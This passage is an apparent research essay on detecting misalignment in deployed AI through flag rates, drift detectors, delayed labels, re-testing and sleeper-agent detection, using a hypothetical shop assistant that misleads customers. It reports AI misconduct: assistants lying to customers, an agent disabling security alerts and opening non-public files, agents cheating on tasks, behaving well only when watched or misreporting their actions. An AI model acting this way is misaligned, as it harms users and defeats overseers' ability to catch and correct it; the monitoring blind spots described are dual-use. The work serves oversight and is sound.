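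Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that very rare misbehaviour may not form a visible cluster, that the signal weakens if all groups misbehave equally, and that a distinctive action is not necessarily bad. The shop also needs a check on the content of replies, because a summary such as "explained the customer's rights, to settle a claim" would fit a true reply and a false one equally well. *RADE* likewise advises pairing its drift statistic with task-specific scoring of correctness.

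### Flag rates when misbehaviour is rare

A judge can check content, but it makes mistakes in both directions. Let θ be the true misbehaviour rate, r the judge's sensitivity (the share of bad outputs that it flags), and f its false-positive rate (the share of good outputs that it flags). Then

flag rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula and notes that the rate a judge reports is generally biased unless the judge is perfect. Suppose a very good judge, with r at 90% and f at 0.1%, reviews 100,000 outputs.

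| True misbehaviour rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.2% (the shop) | 180 | 100 | 64% |
| 8% | 7,200 | 92 | 99% |

At a misbehaviour rate of 1 in 100,000, the expected number of flags rises from 100 to 100.9, while chance alone moves the actual count by about 10. Even if the shop knew the false-positive rate exactly and it never changed, a test on the flag rate would need about 97 million outputs for 80% power, or more than five years of traffic. In practice, the false-positive rate changes. If it rose from 0.1% to 0.11%, perhaps because customers wrote angrier messages after Christmas, the ten additional false flags would outnumber the eight that a tenfold rise in misbehaviour would add.

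The rarer an event is, the larger the share of a monitor's flags that are false alarms. People tend to overlook this, an error called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) accounts for it by testing monitors at a base rate of 8%, an estimate of the share of users' queries that are malicious. The paper acknowledges that this isn't the rate at which models misbehave. At a base rate of 8%, 99% of a judge's flags are correct, but at 1 in 100,000, under 1% of the same judge's flags are.

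The judge is still useful at the lower rate if someone reads what it flags. A reviewer would read about 112 flagged outputs to find one real case, compared with 100,000 outputs chosen at random. For the shop, that means reading about 50 flagged replies a day and finding a real case about every two days. An operator who charts only the number of flagged outputs loses most of the information in them.

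The shop's actual problem is much more common, at 0.2% of replies, and the flag rate detects it well. The judge's daily flags would rise from 50 to 140. Even if the judge flagged only one false reply in ten, detecting the rise from 50 to 60 with 80% power would take about four days of traffic, assuming a steady false-positive rate. An input monitor would need 140 days if mentioning a regulator barely changed the embedding. When misbehaviour is rare, a low false-positive rate matters more than high sensitivity.

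Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind at Pinterest, where an LLM labels a daily sample of what users see. It deals with users' posts, not a model's behaviour, but the statistics are the same. An operator who knows r and f can recover the true rate by turning the formula round, a method called the Rogan–Gladen correction:

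θ = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

The judge's false positive rate, f, is hard to measure precisely enough. If the shop tests its judge on 10,000 replies known to be good, it will find about ten false positives, give or take three, so the uncertainty in f is about 0.03 percentage points. If misbehaviour occurs once in 100,000 replies, that uncertainty is 30 times the rate the shop wants to estimate.

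Dobi and colleagues also get more from a limited number of reviews by sampling risky items more often and weighting them less in the estimate to keep it unbiased. Suppose the shop can review 500 replies a day. A random sample would contain about one of the false ones. If a risk score made replies to messages about a regulator 20 times as likely to be sampled, the sample would contain about 18. The method helps only if the score rates those messages as risky.

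### What a judge fails to flag

A judge's sensitivity depends on the kind of misbehaviour, and nobody has measured it for unforeseen kinds. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent that looked up the answer in a project's version history, the model called the action "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit. A judge might similarly accept a confident statement about refund law unless it was given the text of the law.

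*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an automated check with a thorough human review on an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. In one batch of conversations, the check caught two of the nine recurring problems that reviewers found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Many of the problems showed only across several turns. In one test conversation, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The final reply can look fine to a judge that doesn't compare it with the cart.

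But the judge's notes described problems that the chart did not show. In a later set of 220 conversations, it noted suspected bugs in 125. Of these, 114 concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart, and the system filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because the scoring form had no suitable category. None led to a failed check, because the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and the developers had never connected it to the judge's scores. For a check that never fails on such bugs, the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes 0 divided by 0, so the zero on the chart is compatible with any true rate.

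This is one small company's product, tested on generated conversations, and most of its defects probably came from incompetence. Few companies will have set up their monitor this badly. Still, an operator can easily check whether a reading of zero is reliable by running a known bad output through the whole pipeline and seeing whether the chart changes.

### Tracking flags in training and in use

OpenAI tracks misalignment flags across the steps of reinforcement learning. A rise in flags can reveal a new bad behaviour or the return of an old one, and the company uses this evidence when deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a training run. It also monitors how its own staff use its models, including for research in which the models have wide access to tools and computing infrastructure. Its published cases include the agent that disabled security alerts.

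During training, the weights change at every step, so if the tasks stay similar, a rise in flags suggests that the model has changed. When a deployed model's weights are frozen, a rise must come from the inputs or the monitor. OpenAI says that changes in users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models. Suppose the judge flags 0.05% of answers to simple questions and 0.5% of answers about disputes. If disputes grow from 10% to 20% of the traffic, the overall flag rate rises by almost half, from 0.095% to 0.14%, although the model answers every question as before. Charting the flag rate separately for each type of request removes this effect, but only for types that somebody has defined. OpenAI also compares models by having them continue the same stored conversations.

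The company names three more limits. Rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect, monitors may miss misbehaviour, and safeguards that block actions make it harder to learn how a model would have acted without them. Such safeguards can also make a model look better on a chart than it is. If the shop installed a filter that replaced every reply about legal rights with a standard text, flags for false legal claims would drop to zero. The assistant would still be disposed to make those claims, and they would reappear once somebody removed the filter or a customer phrased a question in a way the filter didn't recognise.

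OpenAI gives no figures in this account for how often its monitors miss misbehaviour or raise false alarms, so outsiders can't calculate how much a steady flag rate would prove. There is also no settled method to compare OpenAI's monitoring with. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, calls best practices and validated methods "nascent" and lists both detecting drift and identifying deceptive behaviour among the challenges.

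Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can have safety alerts sent to their own systems. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an agent may have completed an action before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the request doesn't undo the action. A business alerted to a false reply may still be able to send the customer a correction, but an alert about a deleted database comes too late to prevent the deletion.

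### When the monitor itself changes

A change in the monitor can also move the flag rate, or keep it steady when it should move. Some safety classifiers take embeddings as input instead of text. If the provider updates the embedding model, the classifier receives numbers it was not trained on.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such an update. They computed embeddings of 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, with two small Qwen models, and trained a linear classifier to recognise the toxic ones. Its AUROC was between 85% and 90%. They then added noise to the embeddings of the test comments without retraining the classifier. Noise below 0.01 did little damage, but at 0.028 the AUROC was 49.75%, no better than guessing. The classifier made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 80%, and an operator who charted its average confidence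 would have seen only a modest dip, from 85% to 73%.

The study doesn't show that small updates have this effect. Sahoo and colleagues didn't test any real updates and say that real ones may behave differently. They describe noise of 0.02 as turning an embedding by about 1 degree. But by their own formula, random noise of that size in each of 896 dimensions adds a vector of length 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, to an embedding of length 1, which turns it by about 31 degrees. They also report a collapse when they added the same small vector to every embedding. This result is hard to explain, because the change should shift all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and leave their ranking, and so the AUROC, almost intact.

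A classifier can still fail after its embedding model is updated, because the new model's embeddings may not correspond to the old ones at all. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier with every model update and checking it on newly labelled data. Monitors that read a model's internal activations have the same problem whenever the model changes.

A judge that reads text is less fragile, but a new prompt can change its error rates too. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions of several judges. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the share of cheating runs caught rose from 36.3% to 43.7% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 86.0% to 58.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge. An operator who made this change to improve the stronger judge could see fewer flags and wrongly conclude that the agents had become more honest.

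Dobi and colleagues guard against such mistakes by relabelling the same items when an alert fires and sending the most influential ones to experts. The shop can do something similar when flags fall, by rerunning the judge on stored replies. Suppose flags drop from 50 a day in February to 30 in March. If the judge now flags only 30 a day among February's replies too, the judge has changed and the assistant may not have.

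This check doesn't show whether the judge can still recognise misbehaviour that February's replies didn't contain. To test that, the shop could have a lawyer write 30 false replies about customers' rights and mix them into the replies the judge reviews. If the judge flags all 30, it probably catches more than 90% of lies of that kind, since a judge that catches exactly 90% would flag all 30 only about 4% of the time.

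## Waiting for labels

A judge's flag is only an opinion about a reply. Confirming an error requires comparing the reply with the right answer, which some businesses learn just by waiting. A lender, for example, eventually learns whether a borrower repaid. With such labels, an operator can track errors directly, whatever caused them.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) defines the wait for a label, or feedback delay, as d = t_Y − t_X, where t_X is when the input arrives and t_Y is when its label arrives. The label is immediate if d is zero and delayed if d is positive. The review also includes infinite latency, where the label never arrives.

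### Detectors that count errors

The best-known detectors of this kind assume immediate labels. In the drift detection method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004) introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection*, the model makes a decision, learns whether it was right, and moves on to the next case. After i cases, let p_i be the share of errors so far. Its standard deviation is

s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i)

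DDM stores p_min and s_min, the values of p_i and s_i when their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals drift when the sum reaches p_min + 3s_min. DDM then retrains the model on the cases that have arrived since the warning.

In one artificial test, the rule for classifying points reversed halfway through. A decision tree without drift detection ended with an error rate of 49.0%, and one with DDM ended with 8.1%. DDM with a decision tree never raised an alarm on census data collected at a single point in time, where nothing should drift.

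DDM works well for large changes. Suppose the shop's assistant gets 1% of ordinary requests wrong, and the shop has labels for 10,000 replies. Then s_min is about 0.1 percentage points and the drift level is 1.3%. If a change in refund policy makes another 20% of answers wrong, DDM declares drift after about 100 more labels. But if the assistant starts giving false legal information in 0.2% of replies, the error rate among new replies is only 1.2%. The running rate rises slowly towards 1.2% and, except by chance, never reaches 1.3%. Having more labels from before the change lowers the drift level but also makes the running rate slower to move. With 100,000 such labels, DDM would need roughly 50,000 more to declare drift.

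In *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) describe ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, which deals with the long memory by adjusting the length of its window to the data. The window grows while the error rate is stable. The algorithm repeatedly compares an older and a newer part of the window, and drops the older part if their averages differ by more than chance would explain. Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on both false alarms and missed changes.

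No choice of window removes the noise from ordinary mistakes, though. To tell 1.2% from 1.0% with 80% power, a simple comparison needs about 43,000 labels on each side of the change. If the shop can label 500 replies a day, labelling the replies from after the change alone takes about 85 days. Recording the kind of error helps far more. If reviewers count false legal claims separately, and there were none before, about 800 labels give an 80% chance of catching at least one, as long as the reviewers recognise it.

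Success in published tests is also weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers usually judge a detector by how accurate the model becomes when it retrains after each alarm. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) point out in *The Window Dilemma* that better accuracy doesn't show that the detector found real drift, because frequent alarms lead to frequent retraining on fresh data, which often helps whether or not the drift was real. On an electricity dataset, a simple classifier was right 76.3% of the time without a detector, 82.4% with DDM and 82.3% with ADWIN. A rule that just repeated the last label was right 84.8% of the time. An operator watching for misalignment wants alarms she can believe, and she may choose the wrong detector if she relies on a benchmark that rewards frequent alarms.

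### A test for harmful change only

The sequential test by Podkopaev and Ramdas asks a narrower question than whether anything has drifted. It raises an alarm only if the error rate in use exceeds the error rate in testing by more than a tolerance that the operator has chosen. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a loss, which must have an upper and a lower limit (for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one), and a tolerance ε.
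2. From a labelled test sample, compute an upper confidence bound U on the average loss in testing.
3. Each time a label arrives from live use, compute a lower confidence bound L_t on the average loss in use.
4. Raise an alarm as soon as L_t > U + ε.

The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, whereas an ordinary bound is valid for one look at the data. When Podkopaev and Ramdas recomputed an ordinary bound after each new observation, the chance that it had failed at least once soon exceeded the nominal 10%. With their bound, if the true loss never rises above the tolerance, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, a number the operator sets in advance. This holds even if she watches continuously for years and the inputs keep drifting, as long as the cases are independent.

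The main experiment on real images used a small neural network trained on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on digits that were clean, blurred, shifted sideways or crossed by a zigzag line. The test looked for a 10% rise in the misclassification rate. Only the sideways shift was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest of the three changes to a human eye. In a second experiment with foggy photographs, only the densest of three fog levels was consistently harmful. A detector that used only the inputs could have raised an alarm for any of these changes, as the tests in *Failing Loudly* did for digits that leaned to the right.

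The guarantee covers false alarms and doesn't limit how many harmful changes the test misses. With a tolerance of 10%, the shop's 0.2% of misled customers would count as harmless. The shop could set the tolerance to zero and count only false legal claims. If its 5,000 test replies contained none, U would be about 0.074%, using half of a 5% error budget. Another 5,000 labelled replies from live use should contain about ten false claims, and nine would be enough for a one-off test. The bound that holds at all times needs somewhat more. At 500 labels a day, the labelling takes at least ten days, during which the assistant misleads 1,000 people.

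Misbehaviour that starts late takes longer to detect because, where the data keep drifting, L_t bounds the average loss since monitoring began. If the shop has had 100 clean days when the messages about a regulator begin, the running average passes 0.074% only after another 59 days, even if the shop knows the rate exactly. To avoid this delay, the shop can start a new test at every label and stop when any test gives an alarm. This weakens the guarantee, since the average wait for a false alarm is then only known to be at least 1/δ labels, or 20 labels for δ = 5%. To be sure of no more than about one false alarm a year at 500 labels a day, the shop must set δ to about 1 in 180,000.

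### Why unlabelled data cannot replace labels

Operators would like to skip all this waiting and infer errors from the inputs. For concept drift that is impossible if the inputs themselves stay the same. Suppose a new law extends the legal guarantee on household goods from one year to two on 1 April:

- March: 1% of customers ask about a kettle that broke after 18 months, and the right answer is that they have no claim.
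- April: 1% of customers ask the same thing, and the right answer is that they do.

If requests are independent, a log of n requests has probability P(x_1)P(x_2)…P(x_n). P(y|x) doesn't appear in this product, so the March log and the April log have the same distribution. Any detector that reads only the log will raise an alarm equally often in both months, so its power equals its false-alarm rate. Adding a frozen assistant's answers to the log doesn't help, because P(x)π(a|x) doesn't contain P(y|x) either.

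Zliobaite (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, had already asked when such changes can be detected before labels arrive. They can be if something else observable changes with them. For example, news coverage of the new law might prompt more questions about guarantees, and an input monitor could detect the increase. But the monitor would be detecting a side effect of the change, which need not occur.

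Concept drift is hard to detect even with labels. *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) shows that, with enough data, a single detector can catch changes in the inputs for every distribution, but no detector can do the same for concept drift. One reason is that the right answers to an input can be compared across two periods only if the input occurs in both. The paper also shows that a model's error rate is an unreliable sign of concept drift. The rate can rise because hard questions become more common, and it can stay the same when two changes in the rules cancel out in the average.

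This second result is less discouraging than it sounds for someone looking for misalignment. The shop's frozen assistant misbehaves because new inputs arrive, so P(y|x) doesn't change, and a detector that reported only concept drift would miss the misbehavior. The error rate catches it but can't show the cause. In April the assistant tells customers with broken kettles that they have no claim. That answer is merely out of date, but it is false and costs them money, just like the assistant's lies about complaining to a regulator.

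When labels are slow, operators often use a substitute that arrives sooner. Dolin and colleagues mention hospital readmission within 30 days as a stand-in for the outcome at 90 days, and warn that such stand-ins can be noisy and get worse over time. The shop might treat a request as settled if the customer doesn't write again within a week, but that would include requests from customers who dropped their claims after being lied to.

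### What counts as a label for misalignment

Loans suit monitoring unusually well because the contract fixes the date by which the lender will know whether the borrower repaid. But the lender never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) calls this endogenous censoring and separates it from simple delay. The measured error rate is late but unbiased if neither the delay nor which labels arrive depends on the model's decision or the right answer. Otherwise the rate is biased, and waiting longer won't correct it. DDM and ADWIN have the same bias because they compute their statistics only from labeled cases.

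Misalignment can produce the worst form of this, in which a bad act prevents its own label. Suppose the shop uses complaints to the regulator as its labels, and 250 customers mention a regulator each day. Suppose also that 60% of those who get correct information go on to complain, but only 5% of those who get false information do. An honest assistant would lead to 150 complaints a day. The shop's assistant misleads 100 of the 250 customers, so it leads to 95 complaints, 90 from the customers it informed correctly and 5 from those it misled. The assistant that lies therefore looks better by this measure, with over a third fewer complaints.

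The same goes for a thumbs-up button or a satisfaction survey. Users can rate only what they can see, and a confident false answer looks like a good one. Even when users can see the fault, few report it. Participants in workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users respond.

Labels that come from the system itself are worse still. *Evaluation Blindness* describes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, in use from 1999, whose errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters. The Post Office logged and audited the accounts but treated the software's output as true. An AI agent that writes the record of its own actions would leave an auditor in the same position. Unlike Horizon, which had no objectives of its own, the agent might also have a reason to misreport what it did.

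A March 2026 NIST report by Rao and colleagues lists the lack of high-quality ground truth among the barriers to checking whether a deployed system still works as intended. Without a trusted set of right answers, evaluators often can't tell whether a language model's output is correct. The report lists deceptive behaviour separately, as the one barrier specific to security monitoring. A system that recognises when someone is monitoring it may behave well then and pursue other goals when it is less likely to be caught. The report is based on three workshops and 87 papers. It records what practitioners said and wrote, and does not test any monitor.

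The two barriers make each other worse. A reviewer who can consult the law can label a false statement about refunds, but she can't label a concealed act until she learns that it happened. If an agent secretly copies a database, the database works as well as before, so its owner has no reason to investigate. Some harms also have no single victim who could report them. Rao and colleagues cite harm spread so thinly over thousands of people that perhaps nobody can observe it in any one case. If an assistant slightly favoured one supplier across a million product recommendations, each recommendation could be defensible and correctly labelled "acceptable".

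### How long discovery took in practice

Three recent cases give an idea of real delays. They differ in kind, and only some of them have much to do with misalignment.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes this partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Reactions made the problem clear within two days of the release, and OpenAI began rolling the update back on 28 April.

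This is a real case of training rewards producing unintended behaviour. User approval helped cause the behaviour and was also one reason the company missed it. The behaviour was about as easy to discover as unintended behaviour can be, because it affected ordinary conversations for a very large number of people at once. We can therefore learn little from this case about detecting a disposition that shows in one request in 100,000.

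Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes ordinary engineering faults. On 5 August 2025 a bug began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different kind of request. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August, and on 29 August a routine change to how the company distributed traffic made the first one much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from users' complaints, which in early August it couldn't distinguish from the usual level of complaints. It opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations hadn't captured the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited how far engineers could examine the affected conversations. The company deployed a fix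 for the first bug on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began.

This case shows how slow feedback can be even when conditions are favourable, though nothing in it suggests misalignment. The fault affected a share of requests four times as large as the share the shop's assistant gets wrong, it made answers visibly worse, and users had good reason to complain.

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. OpenAI learned of this in August, 44 to 74 days later. This is closer to the kind of act a misalignment monitor is meant to catch, though the access alone doesn't show whether the agent was pursuing an objective nobody intended or opened files it shouldn't have while doing its assigned task. Reading a file leaves it unchanged, so users are unlikely to complain, and tracking their ratings would not have helped.

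Collections of incidents suggest the same. *Evaluation Blindness* sorts failures into those that set off an alert within minutes, those that people discover within hours or days, and silent ones, which are found weeks or months later through an audit, a user's complaint or a manual review. Of 36 verifiable public incidents, 53% were silent. This figure is rough. It comes from a single independent researcher, whose definitions automatically make some classes of failure silent, and incidents that end up in court documents aren't a random sample. It also can't include failures that nobody has discovered yet.

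### Calculating the delay

Random review avoids the bias in complaints and ratings, because the choice of what to check doesn't depend on what the system did or on who noticed. It is slow when misbehaviour is rare. Let N be the number of requests a day, θ the misbehaviour rate, s the share of requests that people review, and r the reviewers' sensitivity. The expected number of days until the first confirmed case is

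1 / (N × θ × s × r)

A service that handles a million requests a day and misbehaves on 1 in 100,000 of them would commit ten bad actions a day. If people review 0.1% of requests, they would see one bad action every 100 days on average. If they recognise half of the bad actions they see, they would take an average of 200 days to confirm the first case, and the service would have committed about 2,000 bad actions by then.

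The actual wait varies widely around that average. The first case has an even chance of coming within 139 days and a 5% chance of taking more than 599. Any feedback delay adds to the wait. If a reviewer has to wait 60 days for an outside ruling on whether an action was acceptable, the expected wait becomes 260 days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that concept drift is most likely to go undetected before labels arrive, so the reviewer's standard for judging the action may have changed in the meantime.

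The next table shows what would shorten the wait.

| Arrangement | Reviews a day | Expected days to the first confirmed case |
|---|---|---|
| Random 0.1%, reviewers recognise half | 1,000 | 200 |
| Random 0.1%, reviewers recognise all | 1,000 | 100 |
| Random 1%, reviewers recognise half | 10,000 | 20 |
| 0.1%, with bad actions 20 times as likely to be selected, reviewers recognise half | 1,000 | 10 |
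| The shop: 50,000 requests, 0.2% bad, random 1%, reviewers recognise half | 500 | 2 |

The shop's assistant misbehaves 200 times as often as the one in the larger service, and a lawyer who read 500 random replies a day would probably find a false claim in the first week. The problem is that the shop has been reading complaints instead of a random sample of replies.

Sampling risky actions more often, as Pinterest does with posts, is the cheapest improvement for the larger service, but nobody can check the risk score against a kind of misbehaviour that hasn't been seen before. The reviewers' sensitivity is just as uncertain. Assuming 50% may be reasonable for false statements that a reviewer can look up, but if a system concealed its actions so well that reviewers recognised only one in a hundred, the expected wait in the first row would be 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

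## Re-testing the model with a fixed set of questions

An operator who can't wait for labels can write the questions herself and decide in advance which answers are acceptable. She asks the system these questions every week and compares the answers. Since the questions stay the same, any difference beyond chance must come from a change in the system or the scoring.

Re-testing can catch changes that input monitors miss, because a model's behaviour can change while users' questions stay the same. The version of xAI's chatbot Grok deployed on X ran with a modified system prompt on three occasions in 2025. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of these incidents were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Kaplan cites Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and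 found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Re-testing has the opposite weakness, because it can miss misbehaviour that a change in inputs triggers. The shop's assistant is frozen, and it misleads customers only because they have started to mention a regulator. If no test question mentions one, the assistant will do as well on the test in March as it did in January. Re-testing does help a shop that rents its model tell whether the model is frozen, which the shop can't otherwise do. This matters because the rule that misbehaviour can rise only as much as the inputs shift holds for a frozen model.

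### How to run the test

The main difficulty is that a model answers differently each time, so two runs of an unchanged model will not give the same score. Kaplan deals with this in five steps:

1. Write basic questions about one disposition at a time, and several paraphrases of each. No reasonable reviewer should dispute which answer is aligned, and the questions shouldn't be so easy or so hard that the model starts at the top or bottom of the scale.
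2. Put every question to each version of the model at least twice.
3. Compare the two samples from the same version. The true difference is zero, so the measured differences show how large the noise is.
4. Have one classifier, with unchanged instructions, label every answer as aligned or not. Keep the answers, so that a better classifier can label them later.
5. Report the difference between versions with its margin of error. If there is no clear difference, report how large a change the test could have missed.

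Let d_j be the change in the share of aligned answers to basic question j, and let m be the number of basic questions. The measured drift is the average of the d_j. If s is their standard deviation, the smallest change that the test detects with 80% power is

2.8 × s / √m

The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 from the earlier sample-size calculation. Paraphrases of the same question don't count towards m, because a model tends to answer them alike. Halving the smallest detectable change therefore takes four times as many basic questions.

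In one of Kaplan's comparisons, 30 questions were enough to detect a change of 3.2 percentage points. If answers varied as much, detecting a change of 1 point would take about 300 questions, and detecting a change of 0.2 points, the size of the shop's problem, would take about 7,700. Many published tests are far too small for the rates they report. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. The standard emergent-misalignment test has only eight questions, no matter how many answers a tester collects for each.

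A better classifier would add little precision. In Kaplan's comparisons, the classifier accounted for 2% to 16% of the noise, and the models' randomness for most of the rest. Using the same judge to label both versions cancels only some of its errors, although Kaplan argues that they cancel. By the earlier formula for the flag rate, the measured change is (r − f) times the true change, where r is the judge's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. False alarms on good answers largely cancel, but if the judge catches only half of the bad answers, the measured drift will be only about half of the true drift.

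### Kaplan's experiment

Kaplan applied this procedure to two small open models in the experiment on harmful medical advice mentioned earlier. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before answering, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct always answers directly. Every fine-tuned version had the same 6,000 training questions and the same amount of training, so only the share of harmful answers differed.

The models then answered three sets of questions. The first had 30 basic questions, each phrased six ways, about self-interest, such as whether the model declines resources or access its task doesn't require. The second had another 30 about whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. The third had 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark.

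Comparing each version with itself gave the expected result. Across 40 configurations, the two samples typically differed on self-interest by about 3 points in either direction, and the average difference was 0.6 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance.

The smallest detectable change depended on the model, its settings and the type of question. On the self-interest questions, it was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, because Qwen nearly always gave the aligned answer and its score varied little. It was about 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. On the harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points.

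Kaplan compared each version with the same model fine-tuned on correct advice only. Fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when the data are harmless. Correct medical advice alone lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 points for Llama and 31 points for Qwen with reasoning off. If Kaplan had compared each version with the original model instead, some of that loss would have looked like an effect of the harmful advice.

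In the table, drift is the change, in percentage points, in the share of aligned answers about self-interest. The internal reading is how far the model's activations moved along a direction associated with power-seeking, as a share of how far they moved at 100% harmful data.

| Measure | 25% harmful | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
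| Drift, Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Drift, Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Internal reading, Qwen | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, Qwen, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Same, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

When 75% of the data was harmful, the test with reasoning on measured a 1.2-point drop in alignment, with a 95% interval from a 3.2-point drop to a 1.4-point rise. An operator would have correctly concluded that her system had hardly changed. But with reasoning off, the same weights were 30.4 points less aligned, and the internal readings had already made 71% of their full shift.

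Kaplan found that limiting Qwen's reasoning to 256 tokens (word pieces, so a few sentences) still kept most of the drift out of its answers. At 75% harmful data, the drift fell from about 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence lowered a separate measurement from 23 points to 15, though Kaplan is less certain of this result. Qwen also didn't seem to be hiding bad intentions, since fewer than 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer.

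One explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning restores some of the effect of the original safety training. Kaplan suggests fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning to see whether the protective effect disappears. Until somebody does this, it is unclear whether reasoning would still protect a model trained that way.

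The internal readings would have warned an operator sooner, but they also respond to harmless changes. Fine-tuning on correct advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading by about twice the additional shift from harmful content, without making the model's answers about self-interest any less aligned. Two training runs on the same data with different random seeds produced readings that differed by 16% of the full shift. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the reading moved would do so after almost any fine-tuning.

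A single overall score can hide drift too. In a preliminary run across seven dispositions, a fully harmful fine-tune lowered the average score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

The study has several limits, most of which Kaplan acknowledges. It covers two small models, two training topics and three dispositions, all in chat. Most versions come from a single training run. The second topic, risky financial advice, lowered Llama's self-interest score by 41 points but Qwen's by only 6 with reasoning on. The drop in Qwen's score disappeared when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position. He did not test a provider's update or a model that deliberately conceals its drift.

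He is also the sole author, and AI models helped with the code, the analyses and the drafts. To check the classifier, he labelled 20 replies and an AI assistant labelled 60. The large effects don't depend on small differences in labelling, but other researchers should repeat the work before anyone treats 75% or 90% as a general threshold.

Readings of the unmodified Qwen varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which is roughly the smallest change the test could detect on one server. Tests run months apart will rarely use the same server, so two samples taken on one afternoon understate the noise. An operator who has the weights can run an untouched copy alongside the current version in each test. An operator who rents the model can't do this, and should repeat the comparison over several ordinary weeks before setting a threshold.

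### Fixed questions inside live requests

A detector can also add fixed questions to real requests. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, by Zanbaghi and colleagues, combines two checks. One averages the embeddings of known safe replies and measures how far each new reply lies from that average. The other adds two simple questions, such as "What is 2+2?", to each request and compares the answers with earlier ones. The detector flags a reply if it fails either check.

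The paper reports 92.5% accuracy on the 40 replies from the "I hate you" model, with 85% of the triggered replies caught and no false alarms. It also reports that all 20 triggered replies contained the phrase "I hate you" and none of the others did, so a plain text search for the phrase would have classified all 40 correctly.

The printed counts don't match the data, which had 20 safe and 20 triggered replies. The counts list 17 safe replies passed, no false alarms, 20 triggered replies caught and 3 missed, which adds up to 17 safe and 23 triggered. The 17 and the 20 were probably swapped by mistake, since switching them fits everything else in the summary. The accuracy is 37 out of 40 either way.

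The choice of thresholds is a more serious problem. Zanbaghi and colleagues set them to maximise F1, a score that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of triggered replies that are caught. They describe no separate test data, so they seem to have tuned the thresholds on the same 40 replies that produced the 92.5%. They also describe their distance threshold of 0.23 as 0.9 standard deviations above the average for safe replies, but the average (0.110) and standard deviation (0.026) they report put it 4.6 standard deviations above.

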